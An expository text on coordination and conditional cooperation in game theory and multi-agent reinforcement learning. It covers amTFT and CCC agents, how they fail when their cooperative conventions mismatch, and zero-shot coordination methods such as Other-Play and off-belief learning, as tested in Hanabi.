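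Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states negotiating international treaties nearly always face both problems too. Earlier scholars had classed issues as either coordination problems, such as air traffic conventions, or Prisoner's Dilemmas, such as arms limitation. There are many ways to write an arms or trade agreement, and states have to settle on one before they can enforce it. When they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of retaliation makes an agreement easier to enforce. But they will also live with its terms for longer, which gives them a reason to hold out for better ones. In the A/B/D game, by contrast, neither player has anything to gain by holding out, because A and B are equally good for both.

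### Changing the rewards

A second way to remove the temptation to defect is to change what the players earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agreements in which players commit, before the game, to pass on fixed shares of their rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation becomes dominant if each player passes on more than a quarter. If the players of the A/B/D game each pass on half, the payoffs become:

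| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **D** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

(A, A) and (B, B) are now equilibria, since a player who switches from either one to D drops from 3 points to 1.5. But the players still have to choose between them. If a partner is sure to cooperate but may pick either A or B, D guarantees 1.5 points, while guessing between A and B averages 1.5. With three equally likely ways to cooperate, guessing averages only 1 point. A player might therefore still choose D out of caution rather than to exploit their partner.

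Willis and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison. Each player who cooperates gives 1.5 points to each of the other two, and each player who defects gains 1 point. If all three make the same choice, each also loses 1 point. One interpretation is a country where public projects need taxes, but the government wastes the money if everybody pays in full. The players' combined score is 6 if all cooperate, 7 if one defects, 5 if two defect and 0 if all defect. The best outcome therefore has exactly one defector, who can be any of the three players.

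Without transfers, each player does at least as well by defecting as by cooperating, whatever the others do. If each player keeps three-fifths of their rewards and passes one-fifth to each of the other two, the three best outcomes all become equilibria. In each of these, one player defects and gets 3 points, while the other two cooperate and get 2 each. But agreeing to these transfers does not determine who defects. The total falls from 7 to 6 if all three cooperate, and to 0 if all three defect.

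Equal shares cannot determine which player defects because they treat all players alike. Willis and colleagues show that unequal shares can make one of the best outcomes dominant, but the players have to agree beforehand on which one. They also have to give up more of their rewards, with each keeping as little as 3/11 of its own. The chosen defector gets about 1.1 points and the others about 3 each, so the players may well disagree about who should defect. If a shared signal picked the defector, they could use equal shares instead.

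### How the players rank the options

Coordination problems also differ in what the players want. In the matching game, both players value the two options equally, so each player's choice depends only on what they expect the other to do. Sharing rewards changes nothing, because both players already receive the same payoff for every outcome.

In the Stag Hunt, both players rank the options the same way. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch hares alone, and catches more if the other isn't after them too. Willis and colleagues use these payoffs:

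| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Skyrms explains in *The Stag Hunt* that a hunter's rational choice depends on what that hunter believes about the other. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p for hunting stag and 3p + (1 − p) for hunting hare, so hunting stag is better only if p is above one half.

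The Stag Hunt is a coordination problem only in the wider sense that the players must settle on one of several equilibria. It has a single cooperative pair, so its cooperative strategies are exchangeable, and two players who both mean to cooperate will succeed. Cooperation can still fail if one player doubts the other and plays safe. Swapping the payoffs of 3 and 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma produces this Stag Hunt. Swapping the payoffs of 0 and 1 as well makes cooperating the best choice whatever the partner does. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, describes this route from a social dilemma to a game in which the players' interests are fully aligned.

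In Bach or Stravinsky, another name for Battle of the Sexes, the players rank the options in opposite ways. Stastny and colleagues give a symmetric version:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matches give the highest total, 5. The players get nothing if both insist on their favourite or both give way. In one equilibrium, each picks its own favourite with probability 3/5, so they match only 48% of the time. Each then expects 1.2 points, less than either would get from matching on the other's favourite. Pooling the rewards would remove the conflict by giving each player 2.5 points for either match, but they would still need to choose the same option.

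A coin toss that both players can see does better, because it settles the choice and gives each player 2.5 points on average. Stastny and colleagues consider this the most reasonable solution of the symmetric game, though an asymmetric game may have no such obvious compromise.

If the game repeats, the players can also take turns. Early language models were bad at this. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite when its partner alternated between the two options. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such results with the models' surprisingly cooperative play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Taking turns also requires the players to agree on whose favourite comes first, because if each starts with its own and both then alternate strictly, they never match.

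## What do conditional cooperators do when their ways of cooperating do not match?

A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as its partner appears to do the same, so it needs a test of whether the partner is cooperating. Tit-for-tat checks the partner's last move, which is not enough in a game with many steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that estimates how much the partner gains by departing from a cooperative policy. Peysakhovich and Lerer built one that checks only its own rewards. Both agents judge the partner against the pair of cooperative policies they learned in training. If the partner learned a different pair, the agent may punish a partner that is trying to cooperate, or keep cooperating in a way that earns nothing.

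### Measuring the partner's gain

Lerer and Peysakhovich call their agent approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It plays only one game with an unknown partner, so it has to reward and punish the partner within that game.

amTFT learns a cooperative pair of policies, (π₁ᶜ, π₂ᶜ), through self-play with pooled rewards, and a selfish pair, (π₁ᴰ, π₂ᴰ), through ordinary self-play. It needs an explicit rule for switching between them because ordinary self-play rarely produces conditional cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents that could remember the previous round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is enough memory for tit-for-tat. Every game began as if both players had just cooperated, but the agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation dominant.

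An amTFT agent in the role of player 1 begins with π₁ᶜ. Whenever the partner takes an action a₂ in state s, the agent computes a debit:

d = Q₂(s, π₁ᶜ(s), a₂) − Q₂(s, π₁ᶜ(s), π₂ᶜ(s)).

Q₂ is the partner's expected discounted reward if the players take the two listed actions now and follow the cooperative pair afterwards. The debit is therefore the partner's gain from choosing a₂ instead of the action that π₂ᶜ prescribes. If the debit is positive, amTFT plays the selfish policy for k turns and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than βd from the punishment, where β > 1.

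If an amTFT agent has learned the pair (A, A) in the A/B/D game, a partner who plays D once gets 4 points instead of 3, so the debit is 1. Each turn of mutual defection then gives the partner 1 point instead of 3, a loss of 2. One turn of punishment is enough when β = 1.5, but it takes two when β = 3, if the players discount the future only slightly.

amTFT can lengthen its punishment, which gives it an advantage over tit-for-tat. Garrido-Merchán shows that in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 5 points, tit-for-tat deters defection only if the discount factor is at least 2/3, whereas 1/2 is enough for grim trigger. Grim trigger never forgives, and tit-for-tat forgives once the partner cooperates again, but amTFT returns to cooperation after k turns whatever the partner did during them. In an endless game, a partner that keeps defecting can therefore exploit amTFT again after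 every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising β each time this happens.

In a large game the agent can only estimate the debit. When the partner makes an unexpected move, amTFT simulates two batches of games from the current state. One batch begins with the move the partner made and the other with the move π₂ᶜ prescribes, and both continue with the cooperative pair. The estimated debit is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two batches. Because these estimates contain errors, amTFT punishes only when their running total passes a set limit, and then resets the total to zero. A higher limit produces fewer false alarms but lets the partner take more before punishment begins.

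A neural network that predicts Q₂ directly would take less computation than simulation, but it is hard to train. Cooperative players in Coins never take each other's coins, so their games contain no examples of the moves the network most needs to evaluate. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a round of training with selfish and random moves, and the network still worked less well than simulation.

### What the amTFT guarantee assumes about the partner

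For the exact version of amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that cooperation is the partner's best choice if punishment can be severe enough. Let d\* be the largest debit that any single move can produce. The condition is that, in every state,

V₂(s, π₁ᶜ, π₂ᶜ) − V₂(s, π₁ᴰ, π₂ᴰ) > d\*/γ.

The left side is what the partner would lose if defection permanently replaced cooperation. The right side is the largest possible gain from one deviation, divided by the discount factor because punishment starts one turn later. If the condition holds, even a partner who knows everything about the game and amTFT does best by playing π₂ᶜ while amTFT cooperates and π₂ᴰ while it punishes.

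In the proof, it is enough to rule out single deviations, because a policy that no single deviation can improve is optimal. During punishment, the partner has no better reply than π₂ᴰ, because the theorem assumes that the selfish pair remains an equilibrium even when the players use it for a limited number of turns. During cooperation, the partner gains at most d\* by deviating. It would lose more than d\*/γ under permanent defection and, because later rewards are discounted, also loses more than d\*/γ under a long enough temporary punishment.

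In the A/B/D game, with (A, A) as the cooperative pair, the condition becomes 2/(1 − γ) > 1/γ, which holds when γ > 1/3. This is essentially the threshold for grim trigger in the same game.

The theorem is consistent with the coordination problem, because an omniscient partner knows that amTFT has learned A and plays A as well. A partner trained elsewhere doesn't know this. If it has learned B, it is not making its best reply, so the theorem doesn't guarantee what the two will earn. If the cooperative strategies are exchangeable, the partner doesn't need to know anything about the agent it meets, because any cooperative policy it may have learned gives the same joint total with π₁ᶜ as π₂ᶜ does.

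The debit also depends on all cooperative pairs splitting the total in the same way. The Keep/Give game violates only this condition. Suppose amTFT has learned (Give, Give) and its partner has learned (Keep, Keep). By keeping, the partner gets 6 points instead of the 5 it would get under (Give, Give). The debit is 1 and amTFT punishes the partner, although the joint total is still 10.

### Coins, Pong and the failure of Grim

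Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins and in a version of the Atari game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the joint total is highest if nobody scores. The agents learned from screen pixels. Selfish training produced agents that tried to score, while cooperative training produced agents that gently hit the ball back and forth. The researchers trained 100 pairs of each kind for Coins and 18 for Pong, and averaged the results of 1,000 games for each combination of strategies.

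They compared amTFT with unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and a strategy they call Grim. Grim has the same two policies as amTFT but compares actions instead of values. The first time the partner's move differs from the one π₂ᶜ prescribes, Grim switches to the selfish policy for the rest of the game.

Three measures summarise the results:

- SelfMatch is what a strategy earns when it plays against itself.
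- Safety is what it earns against a defector, minus what a defector earns against a defector. A large negative number means that defectors can exploit it.
- IncentC is what its partner earns by always cooperating, minus what the partner earns by always defecting. A positive number means that cooperating with it pays.

| Strategy | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: Safety | Coins: IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC |
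|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, amTFT earns nearly as much with itself as two unconditional cooperators do, and it loses far less to defectors than they do. Its partner gets 65 points by cooperating and 32 by defecting. The Pong results are less certain. The full table of matches implies a Safety of −4 and an IncentC of 0 for amTFT, rather than −1 and 2.5. When Peysakhovich and Lerer later tested amTFT with the same 18 pairs of trained agents, they got −5.2 and 2.6. By all these figures, amTFT is much safer than unconditional cooperation in Pong, but it rewards its partner for cooperating only slightly, if at all.

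Grim does as badly as a defector. Two Grim players in Coins score 2 points each, while two amTFT players score 63 each. Even when paired with an unconditional cooperator, Grim scores 109 points, the same as a defector.

An agent can often walk to a coin by many equally good routes. For example, it can go up and then left, or left and then up, and arrive at the same time. If Grim expects one route and the partner takes the other, Grim defects for good. Such mismatches are almost unavoidable in a long game. If the partner makes the expected move 99% of the time, the chance that it does so 500 times in a row is below 1%.

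When amTFT simulates the two routes, the partner collects the same coins either way, so the debit is about zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich regard this tolerance as important to the agent's success, but the tolerance covers only policies with equivalent outcomes. amTFT punishes a different way of cooperating if it gives the partner more than expected, and continues as before if it gives the partner less, however much both players are losing.

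In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired fixed agents with a selfish agent that was still learning. The selfish agent learned to take every coin when its partner cooperated unconditionally, but with amTFT it learned to cooperate, and both earned more. A learner begins without a way of cooperating and can adapt to its partner's, but two agents that have finished training can't adapt to each other.

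### Judging by one's own reward

amTFT has to observe its partner's actions to compute a debit. It can't observe them in Fishery, because the partner is on the other side of the lake. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore designed consequentialist conditional cooperation, or CCC, which bases its decisions on the rewards it has received.

Let ρ_CC be the agent's average reward per step when both players follow the cooperative pair it learned, and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates and the partner defects. CCC sets a threshold between them:

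T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD.

The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above the threshold T and plays the selfish policy otherwise. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. With α near 0, the agent cooperates only while it averages almost the full reward of mutual cooperation, and with α near 1, it keeps cooperating even when it is almost completely exploited.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner plays π₂ᶜ, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation. If the partner's policy keeps the CCC agent's average reward below T, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

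The guarantee about cooperative partners holds because a CCC agent plays selfishly when its average falls below T, which earns it at least as much against a cooperator as cooperating would. Its average rises until it passes T, and the agent returns to cooperation. The guarantee about exploiters holds because an agent whose average stays below T keeps playing its half of the selfish pair. That pair is an equilibrium, so the partner can't earn more than it would by playing its own half.

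The theorem requires that the starting state not affect long-run averages, and that mixing selfish and cooperative play against a cooperator never earn less than steady cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer give a simple case where the second condition fails. If an agent cooperates by walking to the left side of a room and defects by walking to the right side, frequent switching may leave it in the middle with no reward. The agent switches less often if it has two thresholds, a lower one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation.

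Exchangeability matters because of the condition "if the partner plays π₂ᶜ". The agent computes ρ_CC from its own pair of cooperative policies but applies it to every partner. Without exchangeability, a cooperative partner may leave the agent's reward far below T, and CCC cannot tell such a partner from a defector.

### What CCC achieved in Fishery and Pong

Averages are unreliable early in a game, so Peysakhovich and Lerer used a threshold that changes with time. At each step, the agent takes a low percentile of its total reward in simulated games between two cooperators, and the mean of its total reward in simulated games between a cooperator and a defector. It weights the first by 1 − α and the second by α, and adds them to get the threshold. In their Fishery example, they used the tenth percentile and α = 0.05. The agent's total reward mostly stayed above the threshold in games between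 cooperators, but soon fell below it in games against a defector.

In Fishery, each agent had its own half of the lake, a five-by-five grid. The researchers trained 50 pairs selfishly and 50 cooperatively, then drew agents at random for games of 1,000 steps. CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and defectors could not exploit them.

The agents in this tournament had never trained with their opponents. Their success is therefore some evidence that cooperative policies from different training runs are compatible in Fishery, as we would expect because the lake separates the players. We can learn little from it about games where cooperative policies are incompatible.

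In Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with far less computation, because it doesn't have to simulate the consequences of each unexpected move. Peysakhovich and Lerer then made the game riskier. When a player scored, the other had a 10% chance of losing 20 points instead of always losing 2. The expected loss is the same, but a player's opponent can score many times before the player loses any points.

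| Strategy | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC | Risky Pong: SelfMatch | Risky Pong: Safety | Risky Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In 1,000-step games of the risky version of Pong, defecting against CCC was profitable. The defector had already gained too much by the time losses lowered CCC's average reward. Luck affects amTFT much less because it judges moves by their expected effect, although two amTFT agents cooperated less well in this version than in ordinary Pong.

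An agent using CCC can also treat a partner's bad luck as defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe a game in which one person chooses between two dice to decide how to split some money. One die usually gives an even split and the other an uneven one. If a partner chose the fair die but had an unlucky throw, the agent would treat them as a defector. In experiments with this game, people also reacted strongly to the throw, more than to the choice of die.

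When a CCC agent has stopped cooperating, its partner can restore cooperation by giving the agent extra reward until the agent's average reward passes the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". But the partner needs to know how to benefit the agent, and two players with different conventions may not know how to benefit each other.

### Mismatched conventions in the A/B/D game

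The effect of a mismatch is easy to calculate in the repeated A/B/D game. The numbers here come from applying the published rules by hand, not from a reported experiment. Player 1 has learned the pair (A, A) and player 2 the pair (B, B). Both begin by cooperating.

If both are amTFT agents, they play (A, B) in the first round and get 0 each. Player 1 expected its partner to play A and earn 3, so the debit is 0 − 3 = −3. Player 2 computes the same debit for player 1. Neither sees a gain to punish, so they play (A, B) forever. Each correctly finds that the other isn't exploiting it, but both get 0 per round, less than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection.

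Negative debits can do further harm in the practical version of amTFT, which adds them to the running balance. After ten mismatched rounds, the balance is −30. If the partner then starts to defect, it gains 1 point per round more than amTFT's expected payoff for a cooperator. The partner can defect for 30 rounds before the balance returns to zero, and amTFT loses a point in each of them.

Now suppose that both are CCC agents with α = 0.25. The reward for mutual cooperation is 3 and the reward for being exploited is −1, so the threshold is

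T = 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2.

After the first round, each agent has an average of 0 and switches to D. Mutual defection gives each agent 1 point per round, so their averages rise towards 1 but never reach 2. The two agents defect forever, although both were willing to cooperate.

Greater leniency makes the result worse. With α = 0.6, the threshold falls to 0.6. Mutual defection now lifts the agents' averages above the threshold, so they try to cooperate again, mismatch and return to defection. In the long run they average about 0.6 points each instead of 1. With α = 0.8, the threshold is −0.2. The agents average 0 when they mismatch, which is above the threshold, so they mismatch forever, as two amTFT agents do.

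Persisting is better than defecting if a mismatch gives the players more than mutual defection would, but neither amTFT nor CCC agents make this comparison. If (A, B) gave each player 1.5 points instead of 0, two amTFT agents would keep getting 1.5 per round, while two CCC agents with a threshold of 2 would still end up at mutual defection, with 1 each.

### A cooperator that CCC exploits

The mismatch is more one-sided when CCC meets a partner who plays B in every round. This partner never defects, and any player who also chose B would earn 3 points per round with it. But the CCC agent has learned A. Its first rounds, again with T = 2, go as follows:

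| Round | CCC plays | CCC's reward | B-player's reward | CCC's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | D | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | D | 4 | −1 | 2.67 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | D | 4 | −1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | A | 0 | 0 | 2 |

CCC cooperates only when its average is above 2 points, so an average of exactly 2 isn't enough. From the third round on, CCC alternates between D and A. Its average settles at 2 points and its partner's at −0.5.

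If CCC's guarantee for cooperative partners applied here, each player would get 3 points. It doesn't apply because the partner's policy belongs to a different cooperative pair from the one CCC learned. As a result, CCC exploits a cooperator every other round, although it was designed to cooperate with cooperators. Each time its average passes the threshold, CCC tries to cooperate by playing A, but a partner who plays B can't benefit from that.

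A stricter CCC agent exploits the B-player more often. Defecting earns the agent 4 points and a mismatch earns nothing, so it has to defect in T/4 of the rounds to keep its average at the threshold T. With α = 0.05, T is 2.8, so the agent defects in 70% of rounds and the B-player averages −0.7.

Replacing the B-player with an amTFT agent that has learned B may not help. In the practical version of amTFT, CCC lowers amTFT's balance by 3 each time it plays A and raises it by 1 each time it plays D. The balance stays below zero and falls further over time, so amTFT never punishes and averages −0.5, like the unconditional player.

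### Mismatches in trained agents

CCC and amTFT each switch between two policies learned before the game. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) object in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* that pure cooperation and pure defection are not obviously well defined in general. They add that with several players, the right way to cooperate with one agent depends on what all the others do.

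Eccles and colleagues instead propose an agent that learns to reciprocate while it plays. It estimates how much its partner's actions raise or lower its own future reward, and in training it receives a bonus for being equally "nice" in return. In Coins, this agent and a selfish learner earned more together than two selfish learners, but they did not reach the nearly perfect cooperation of amTFT. Eccles and colleagues gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They concluded that purely cooperative and purely selfish policies are worth using where designers can train them in advance. Designers can do this in Coins because cooperation means the same thing for every player, which is to collect only coins of their own colour.

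Stastny and colleagues tested how separately trained amTFT agents play together. The agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, which have one obvious way to cooperate. In two games with conflicting ways to cooperate, agents that aimed at different cooperative outcomes did much worse.

One of these games was a repeated Bach or Stravinsky with unequal payoffs. Agents that aimed at different options got nothing, and amTFT did not respond to the mismatch because it did not treat it as defection. amTFT fails here for the same reason as in the A/B/D calculation. A partner that insists on the other option lowers its own payoff, so its debit is negative.

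The other game was a variant of Coins. Some coins required both players to step on them together and benefited one player more than the other. The less favoured player could also take certain coins alone. Some agents had learned to cooperate in a way that occasionally allowed this, to make the outcome more equal. Partners that had learned to collect only the shared coins classified some of these moves as defection and punished them. Here the debit can be positive, because a player gains from a coin it takes alone.

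Noise also sometimes led amTFT to detect defections that had not occurred, because debits estimated from long simulated games varied so much. Stastny and colleagues therefore compared only the immediate rewards of the partner's actual move and the expected one. This reduces random error, but it can't correct a mismatch, since the expected move still comes from the agent's own cooperative pair.

They also proved that mismatched grim triggers, which lead to permanent defection in the A/B/D game, can fail just as badly in a class of repeated games with unequal payoffs. Each policy is optimal with its own partner, but when the policies are mismatched, both players eventually earn no more than a hostile opponent could limit them to.

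As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave amTFT several ways of cooperating instead of one. Before punishing its partner, the modified agent checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another of these ways. If it does, the agent may change its own behaviour.

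## Can designers who never confer make their agents compatible?

The modified amTFT of Stastny and colleagues looks for another way to cooperate once a mismatch has begun. Designers might instead build agents that are compatible from the first move. Peysakhovich and Lerer, who had assumed exchangeability three years earlier, took up this task with Hu and one other coauthor in the Other-Play paper. That paper defines zero-shot coordination as a setting where designers may agree on a general training method but not on policies for a particular game. Each designer trains an agent alone, and the agents then play together without having practiced together.

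The players in this research share their rewards, so their games pose only the coordination problem.

### Focal points

People can often solve such a problem without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes informal tests of this ability. In one, respondents had to name heads or tails, and two partners would win a prize if they named the same side. Heads got 36 votes and tails 6, so two respondents picked at random would match about 75% of the time. In another, respondents had to meet somebody in New York City without having arranged a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

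Schelling called such an option a focal point. It stands out to both players, and each chooses it expecting the other to do the same. What stands out depends on who the players are. Schelling thought Grand Central might have been the most popular choice because the respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut.

A focal point also has to be unique. Schelling gave people a map and asked where they would go to find a partner who had the same map. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads all picked different ones. If a map has three similar houses, two people who both head for a house meet only one time in three, so they may do better to choose a less prominent feature that occurs only once.

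Names such as "heads" work very well as focal points when every equilibrium gives all players the same payoff, according to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*. But an agent trained from scratch has no shared culture to give those names meaning. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that designers share no names for the options and can rely only on the structure of the game.

### The lever game

In the second version of Hu and colleagues' ten-lever game, nine levers still pay 1 point if both players pull the same one, but the tenth pays 0.9. Two strangers who choose among the nine better levers can only guess which one the other will pull, so they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. If both pull the tenth lever, which is the only one with its payoff, they get 0.9 points every time.

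Self-play never selects the distinctive lever, because the other nine give training partners a higher reward. Two agents that both choose the distinctive lever are not a cooperative pair, since their reward is 0.1 below the maximum. A designer who chooses it accepts this lower reward to use a lever that a stranger can also find.

Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, had already worked out when this sacrifice is worthwhile. In their example, each player hires a different game theorist, and the two advisers have no common names for the options. Matching on any of three identical options gives 12 points, and matching on a fourth gives x. An adviser cannot tell the three identical options apart, so the best advice using only those is to pick one at random, which gives an average of 4 points. The distinctive option is better if x is above 4. In the lever game,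 the threshold is 1/9 of a point.

The advisers also need a shared rule for choosing between recommendations, which Alós–Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm. In the lever game, three recommendations are equilibria that treat the nine identical levers alike. Both players can pull the distinctive lever (0.9 points), choose randomly among the other nine (0.11), or mix all ten in the proportions that make every lever equally good (0.099). Choosing the recommendation that is best for everybody is an obvious candidate for the meta-norm here, but it does not follow from the structure of the game.

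### Other-Play

Other-Play applies the same idea to games too large to analyse by hand. It uses Nash's notion of symmetry, extended to cover renaming states and observations as well as actions. Under these symmetries, the nine better levers can be swapped with one another but not with the distinctive lever.

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected shared reward of a pair of policies, and let φ(π₂) be player 2's policy after the renaming φ. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest value of

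J_OP(π₁, π₂) = average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

If both policies pull the third of the nine better levers, a random renaming makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so J_OP is 1/9. No renaming moves the distinctive lever, so pulling it has a J_OP of 0.9. In the Cat & Dog game, either light code averages 0 over the renamings. Removing the wall earns 5 under every renaming, so Other-Play selects it.

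A designer can train with this objective by giving each agent its own randomly renamed copy of the game in every episode and otherwise using ordinary reinforcement learning. In the lever game, agents trained this way scored 0.9 both with their training partners and with partners they had not trained with.

If every option is interchangeable with another, as in the version where all ten levers give a reward of 1, Other-Play can only recommend a random choice. For such cases, *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets each agent see what the other is attending to during play. Two agents that must pick the same card can use this signal to settle on one.

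### Other-Play in Hanabi

Most of the larger tests use Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The players build one stack in each of five colours, playing cards 1 to 5 in order, and can score at most 25 points. They can see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use a hint to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number, but hints are scarce. The game ends early if the team plays three wrong cards.

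A player can use a hint to convey more than its literal content if both partners follow the same convention. One agent trained by self-play hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Renaming the five colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so Hu and colleagues used these renamings as the symmetries. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was ready to play or safe to discard.

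| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Standard with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improves cross-play scores and barely lowers self-play scores. But the prediction task alone improves cross-play slightly more than Other-Play alone, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what they actually know about their cards.

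Renaming the colours also doesn't change private codes that work the same way for every colour. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which a stranger has no way to guess.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Wrong cards ended 45% of the Other-Play games early and 85% of the self-play games. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. So an agent can do well with separately trained agents from the same method and still do poorly with people.

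### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) tries to prevent private codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's earlier moves. The designer picks a fixed reference policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁. At each step, the agent assumes that π₀ produced every action so far and that both players will follow π₁ from now on. If π₀ acts at random, a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green, because a random player does not choose hints to signal anything else.

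Let h be everything a player has seen and done so far. Q(a | h) is the reward the player expects after action a, under those assumptions about past and future. The new policy chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp(Q(a | h)/T),

where T is a small positive number. A smaller T puts more of the probability on the best action.

For a given π₀ and T, only one policy satisfies this rule. At the last move, there is no future to consider and π₀ alone determines what the past implies, so Q and therefore π₁ are fixed. The policy at the last move then determines the policy at the move before it, and so on back to the start. Self-play has no such fixed basis for interpreting the past, because the meaning of a signal depends on the policy that the agents are still learning.

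In Cat & Dog, Bob treats the light as random and learns nothing from it. If Alice removes the wall, he sees the animal and can answer correctly. Alice expects him to, so she removes the wall. In the version that Hu and colleagues used, she can also quit for 1 point. An agent that assumes its partner acts randomly in the future as well as the past will quit, because a random partner would guess badly even with the wall gone.

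Designers can repeat the procedure. Level 1 uses random play as its reference policy, level 2 uses level 1, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes that hints come from a partner who tries to give useful ones, so it can read more into them. Hu and colleagues compared the levels with Other-Play in two-player Hanabi:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With human imitator |
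|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Rank Bot is one of the Other-Play agents and mostly uses number hints to tell its partner what to play. Color Bot uses colour hints because the researchers rewarded it for them early in training. The human imitator learned from records of games between people.

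Level 1 scores almost 21 points without using any conventions. Level 4 adds about three points, and its cross-play score stays close to its self-play score.

The uniqueness proof requires players to move in turn. If they move simultaneously, as in the matching game, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and may settle on either option. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering simultaneous moves and hiding the first move from the second player. This restores uniqueness but does not guarantee a good result. In the lever game with random play as the reference policy, the second player assumes that the first pulled each lever with probability 1/10, so it expects 0.1 points from each of the nine better levers and 0.09 from the distinctive one. With a small T, it picks one of the nine at random. The first player expects this and does the same. They average about 0.11 points, while Other-Play earns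 0.9.

### Unknown symmetries

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. In Hanabi, the colours are obviously interchangeable, but other games' symmetries may be harder to spot. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding symmetries is computationally hard. Off-belief learning avoids this difficulty, but it needs a simulator that can replay the game from imagined states.

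Cui and colleagues train a series of agents, each to respond as well as possible to the one below it, with a random player at the bottom. Earlier attempts to do this in Hanabi failed because training one agent at a time let each adapt too closely to the finished agent below it. Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the agents at once, so that each had to cope with a changing partner.

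Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a simpler remedy, which is to reward agents for acting more randomly during training. They illustrate the effect with a game in which both players receive the number shown:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

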